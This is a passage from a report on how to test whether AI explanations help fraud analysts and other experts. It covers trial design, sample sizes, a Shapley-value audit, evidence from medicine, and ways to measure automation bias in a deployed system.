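In some jobs, nothing like a cardholder dispute later reveals the right answer, but a panel of experts can supply an answer. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for patients, and the researchers compared them with a panel's doses. They counted a dose as agreeing with the panel's if it changed in the same direction and was within 20% of it.

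### What each screen isolates

| Screen | Compare it with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | | How well analysts do unaided |
| Score | Data only | What the score adds |
| Score and attribution | Score | What the list of features adds |
| Score and context | Score | What past decisions or source records add |
| Score and placebo list | Score and attribution | Whether the contents of the list matter |

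The test should include a screen that shows context without the attribution. Suppose the merchant adds past decisions to the existing list of features, and regret falls. The past decisions might have caused the whole drop while the list only took up reading time, or the list might have helped analysts see which past decisions were relevant. The merchant can't tell whether to keep the list unless it also tests the past decisions alone.

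With a sixth screen showing the score, the attribution and the context, the merchant could measure the effect of context with and without the attribution list and average the two. This makes better use of each review. But showing that context helps *more* when the list is present takes about four times as many reviews as showing an average effect of the same size.

The placebo should match the explanation being tested. For a panel of similar orders, it would be a panel of random past orders. The merchant should show placebos only on old orders whose outcomes it knows, because a misleading panel on a live order could lead a reviewer to decline a real customer's purchase.

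### How many reviews it takes

Suppose analysts are right 82% of the time with the score alone, close to the figure in the 2022 fraud experiment, and the merchant wants to detect a rise to 87%. It uses the 5% significance level and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of reviews per screen is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

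Here p₁ is 0.82 and p₂ is 0.87. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The result is 7.84 × (0.1476 + 0.1131) ÷ 0.0025, or about 820 reviews per screen. Five screens need 4,100 reviews. At 50 seconds each, these take 57 hours, or 19 hours for each of three analysts.

Detecting smaller effects takes many more reviews. A rise from 82% to 84.5% would take about 3,500 reviews per screen to detect. With 500 per screen, Amarasinghe and colleagues had a good chance of detecting a rise only if it was about six points or more.

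The figure of 820 is also a minimum, for three reasons:

- It covers one comparison. If the merchant makes four and tightens the significance level to 1.25% to allow for them, it needs about 1,160 reviews per screen.
- It assumes that every review is of a different order. Three analysts who review the same difficult order will often make the same mistake, so their three reviews provide less information than reviews of three different orders.
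- It concerns accuracy. To detect a rise in the share of frauds caught from 50% to 60%, the merchant needs about 385 frauds per screen, which means nearly 2,600 orders if 15% are fraudulent.

Regret has no equally simple formula, because a few expensive orders can dominate it. The merchant can instead draw many random samples from its past decisions and see how much regret varies by chance at each sample size. Amarasinghe and colleagues drew 1,000 samples of 500 orders to check the uncertainty in their regret figures, and the result closely matched the one from their formula.

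### Testing with three analysts

With hundreds of analysts, the merchant could give each one a single screen and compare the groups. With three, it has to randomise the orders, and every analyst has to use every screen. A rotation avoids most of the problems with the fixed sequence of screens in the 2022 experiment:

| Weeks | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 | Analyst 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Score | Attribution | Context |
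| 3–4 | Attribution | Context | Score |
| 5–6 | Context | Score | Attribution |

The score appears on all three screens. All three are in use during every two-week period, so a holiday rush or a wave of fraud affects them all. In weeks 7 to 12, each analyst uses the screens in reverse order. Each screen then follows each of the others equally often, which helps if using one screen changes how an analyst works with the next.

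The merchant also has to allow for differences between analysts, which can be large. In the 2022 interviews, one analyst considered explanations carefully only if they had consistently fitted past experience, another stopped using them when they made no sense, and a third read and double-checked them. A regression can estimate the effect of each screen while allowing for the analyst, the week and the difficulty of the order, but the merchant should also look at each analyst's results separately, because an average over analysts as different as these three would not describe any of them.

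No analysis can show from three people how analysts elsewhere would respond. A merchant that employs only those three may not need to know.

### Training, feedback and interviews

Analysts need practice with a screen before the merchant starts timing them. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest giving them a training period with each screen, then a performance review, and counting only the decisions they make after that.

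*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. The typical study had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on whether the answers were right. Only ten studies gave feedback in any condition.

Berger and colleagues measured "synergy", which is positive when the person and the AI together do better than whichever of them does better alone. The measure is in standard deviations:

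| Studies with AI explanations | Synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

Explanations may therefore be more useful to people who can learn when the AI is right. However, none of the studies compared the same task with and without feedback, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. The negative figure means that the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, which would often happen if people overruled a good model. It doesn't mean that explanations made people worse.

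Feedback in live fraud review is slow and incomplete, and Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder. For training, the merchant can use old orders with known outcomes and tell the analysts the answer immediately.

The instructions given to analysts also matter. In the 2022 experiment, at least some analysts seem to have checked the stated feature values more carefully than they would in live work, which may account for part of the delay. Amarasinghe and colleagues recommend reminding analysts to treat test orders like any others.

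During the test, the software should record each decision, how long it took and which panels the analyst opened. Analysts can add a confidence rating and the facts they based the decision on. Interviews should come last, since questions about an explanation draw the analysts' attention to it. Interviews can reveal what analysts thought they were trying to achieve and why they ignored a panel, but evaluators should use the recorded decisions to judge whether the explanation helped.

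### The 2026 audit of eight Shapley values

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran the largest test in this report that included fraud analysts. Thirty-seven people, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews. The cases came from five datasets covering card fraud, two kinds of credit risk, income, and health risks in pregnancy. Two kinds of model produced the scores.

Each participant saw cases with different versions of the Shapley value, or with no explanation, in random order. They did not know which version they were seeing. They marked each case as "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues analysed the results with a regression that accounted for the participant's experience, the dataset, the model's uncertainty and the size of its error.

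The table gives their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The ratios for decisions and confidence are relative to giving no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation. If people would otherwise choose a higher confidence rating half the time, an odds ratio of 1.58 means they choose it 61% of the time.

| Version | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
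|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline, zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Fixed baseline, averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version reliably improved decisions, but three raised the odds of higher confidence by about half or more. Inexperience probably doesn't explain the higher confidence, because 25 of the 37 participants already knew Shapley explanations. The professionals spent about 12% less time on a typical case than the other participants, but were no more accurate.

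The explanations didn't save time either. For a typical case, reviews took 16% longer with the baseline of zeros than without an explanation, and between 0% and 11% longer with the other versions.

The accuracy results are imprecise because nine conditions shared the 3,735 reviews, about 415 each if spread evenly. For the baseline of zeros, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.5. If people were right 82% of the time without an explanation, this interval would allow an accuracy of 76% to 87% with one. The audit therefore gives no evidence of a benefit, but it could have missed a five-point improvement like the one in the sample-size example.

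It also provides little evidence about the effect of adding context. Participants could look up raw values in a panel called the data explorer, which also showed how risky each category of a feature had been in the past. An analyst could therefore check whether a stated fact was right and whether it had tended to go with risk. Both checks are close to requests the fraud analysts made in 2022.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe the layout as identical in all conditions, which suggests that people without an explanation also had the explorer, but they don't state outright what that screen contained. If it included the explorer, the audit measured what an attribution adds for people who already have some context, which may have left less for the attribution to add. If it didn't, context and attribution together produced no reliable improvement. Either way, the audit didn't compare context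 with no context, and the explorer showed nothing about colleagues' decisions.

### Automated quality scores

Developers often choose between explanation methods with scores that a computer can calculate, because tests with experts are slow and expensive. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues calculated five of these:

- The deletion score measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain when a program removes the top features from the case.
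- The insertion score measures how quickly the model becomes confident when the program puts them back.
- Sensitivity measures how much the attributions change after a small change to the case.
- Contrastivity measures how much they change when an altered case gets the opposite result.
- Sparsity measures how far the credit is concentrated on a few features.

Sparsity is the sum of the attributions' absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. This ratio is 1 if one feature gets all 90 points and 1.41 if two features get 45 each. A lower ratio means a sparser explanation, which developers usually expect people to find easier.

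The filtered conditional version was the sparsest and had the best insertion and contrastivity scores. The version with a baseline of zeros had the best deletion score, and the uniform version was the least sensitive to small changes. Participants found only these three versions less clear than average, so a developer who chose the best version on any of the five scores would have chosen one of the less clear explanations.

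Across individual cases, none of the scores correlated with greater clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations correlated with lower confidence. Lower confidence isn't necessarily a problem, since confidence rose without better decisions. The scores are still useful for checking whether an attribution describes the model, which is mostly what they measure.

Liao and colleagues suggest simplified tests based on what users need. For example, if reviewers need to know when a model is unsure, researchers can ask them to judge from the explanation whether a prediction is uncertain. These tests still need people, but they take less time than a full trial, so a merchant could use them to discard weak designs early.

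### Evidence from other fields

The fraud results could be unusual, so it helps to compare them with results from other settings. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined the results of 33 studies in which people had to choose an answer.

| Comparison | Effect in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI and explanation against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
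| AI and explanation against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Most of the benefit came from the AI's answer. If people's accuracy in a study had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations would be less than one point. A trial would need about 1,900 people in each group to detect it reliably, which is more than any fraud team could provide. The better studies found smaller effects, so 0.09 may be too high.

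Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, slightly better than the overall average, while explanations based on examples or on "what if" changes had no clear effect. The differences between the types could easily be due to chance. Haag excluded studies in which the same people tried several kinds of support, because experience with one can affect the next. The fraud experiments and the 2026 audit all had that design, so Haag's average provides separate evidence that explanations add little.

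An average can hide tasks where explanations help a lot, as heat maps did for factory inspectors. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology*, recruited 4,302 people online to sort radiology reports into normal and abnormal, and found that explanations improved their performance. Those people were not experts, and might have learned things from the explanations that a radiologist already knows.

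Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, report one of the most favourable results with experts. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases each. Some radiologists had no AI help, some saw a diagnosis from the language model GPT-4, some saw its five most likely diagnoses with short reasons, and some saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis alone (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2).

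Part of this may have come from better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. A regression that adjusted for this difference still found a benefit from the reasoning. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. That comparison used fewer cases, so it might have missed a real benefit.

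Reviews that count favourable studies can overstate how much explanations help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 23 of 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions found an improvement. One improvement was a rise from 82.5% to 88.5% in neurosurgical diagnosis. That rise combines the effects of the AI's answer and its explanation, so it doesn't show how much the explanation added.

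### Measuring automation bias

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Higher confidence is a warning sign but doesn't prove it, because people can feel surer without changing their answers. To measure automation bias, the merchant has to count how often analysts follow the model when it is wrong.

The invented figures below are for a model that is right 85% of the time.

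| | Data only | Score | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts agree with the model when it is right | 70% | 80% | 82% |
| Analysts agree with the model when it is wrong | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Overall accuracy | 70.0% | 77.0% | 77.2% |

With the explanation, analysts accept half of the model's mistakes instead of 40%. If those mistakes are mostly missed frauds, the merchant loses money. A merchant who looks only at accuracy would miss this, because accuracy rises slightly.

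The data-only column is necessary because analysts sometimes make the same mistake as the model without seeing its score. In this example, they do so in 30% of the cases where the model is wrong, so only the increase above 30% can be due to the score or the explanation.

Fraud scores in the review band are middling, so the merchant has to define what counts as a wrong score. It could count genuine orders near the top of the band and fraudulent orders near the bottom. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% takes about 385 of these wrongly scored orders per screen. Adding more wrong scores to the test would save time, but analysts who notice them may trust the model less than they do in live work.

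Spitzer and colleagues measured how often the radiologists' answers matched GPT-4's wrong diagnoses:

| Format | Answers matching a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 25% to 31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% |
| First of five possible diagnoses | 63% to 80% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. When GPT-4's first suggestion was wrong, doctors followed it far more often if it came with a list of alternatives. But GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and not always the same ones, so some of the difference between formats may come from which cases it got wrong.

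Persuasive text can have a similar effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), language models wrote arguments of varying persuasiveness for an AI's predictions. People's average accuracy didn't improve, and their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as on right ones. They also took longer to decide, and their decision times varied more.

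A test can also reveal the information in stages, as in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). An analyst could decide from the data alone, see the score and decide again, then see the explanation and give a final answer. The merchant would learn which piece of information changed the analyst's mind, and whether the explanation helped the analyst recover from a misleading score. Since people may be reluctant to change an answer they have already given, a staged test can underestimate both harm and benefit. It also can't show how long a normal review would take.

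### Signs that a deployed explanation is failing

An explanation that did well in a test can fail later, when the model, the fraudsters' tactics or the analysts' habits change. The merchant can watch for this by permanently leaving the explanation off a random 5% of the orders it reviews. If the team reviews 2,000 orders a week, it will have 800 without an explanation after eight weeks, enough to detect a five-point difference in accuracy once the outcomes are known.

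Confidence that rises without better decisions is a warning sign, as happened in the 2022 experiment. A merchant that collects confidence ratings can check how often analysts' "I'm sure" decisions are right, with and without the explanation. If the explanation makes analysts sure more often, but they are also wrong more often when sure, it is giving them false assurance.

The merchant should also look at approved orders that customers later dispute. If analysts overrule the model less often on those orders when they have an explanation, they may have stopped checking the model's reasons. The facts they cite for their decisions can reveal the same problem. An analyst who used to mention delivery instructions but now cites only the features on the list may no longer be reading the rest of the page.

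Reviewers may also stop reading the explanation. Software records might show that they no longer open the panel or that reviews take the same time with and without it. Sometimes the cause is easy to fix, such as raw SHAP values that mean nothing to the reader. In other cases, reviewers have correctly decided that the explanation doesn't help them. If decisions are no worse on orders reviewed without the explanation, the merchant can remove it from the page so that analysts have less to read.
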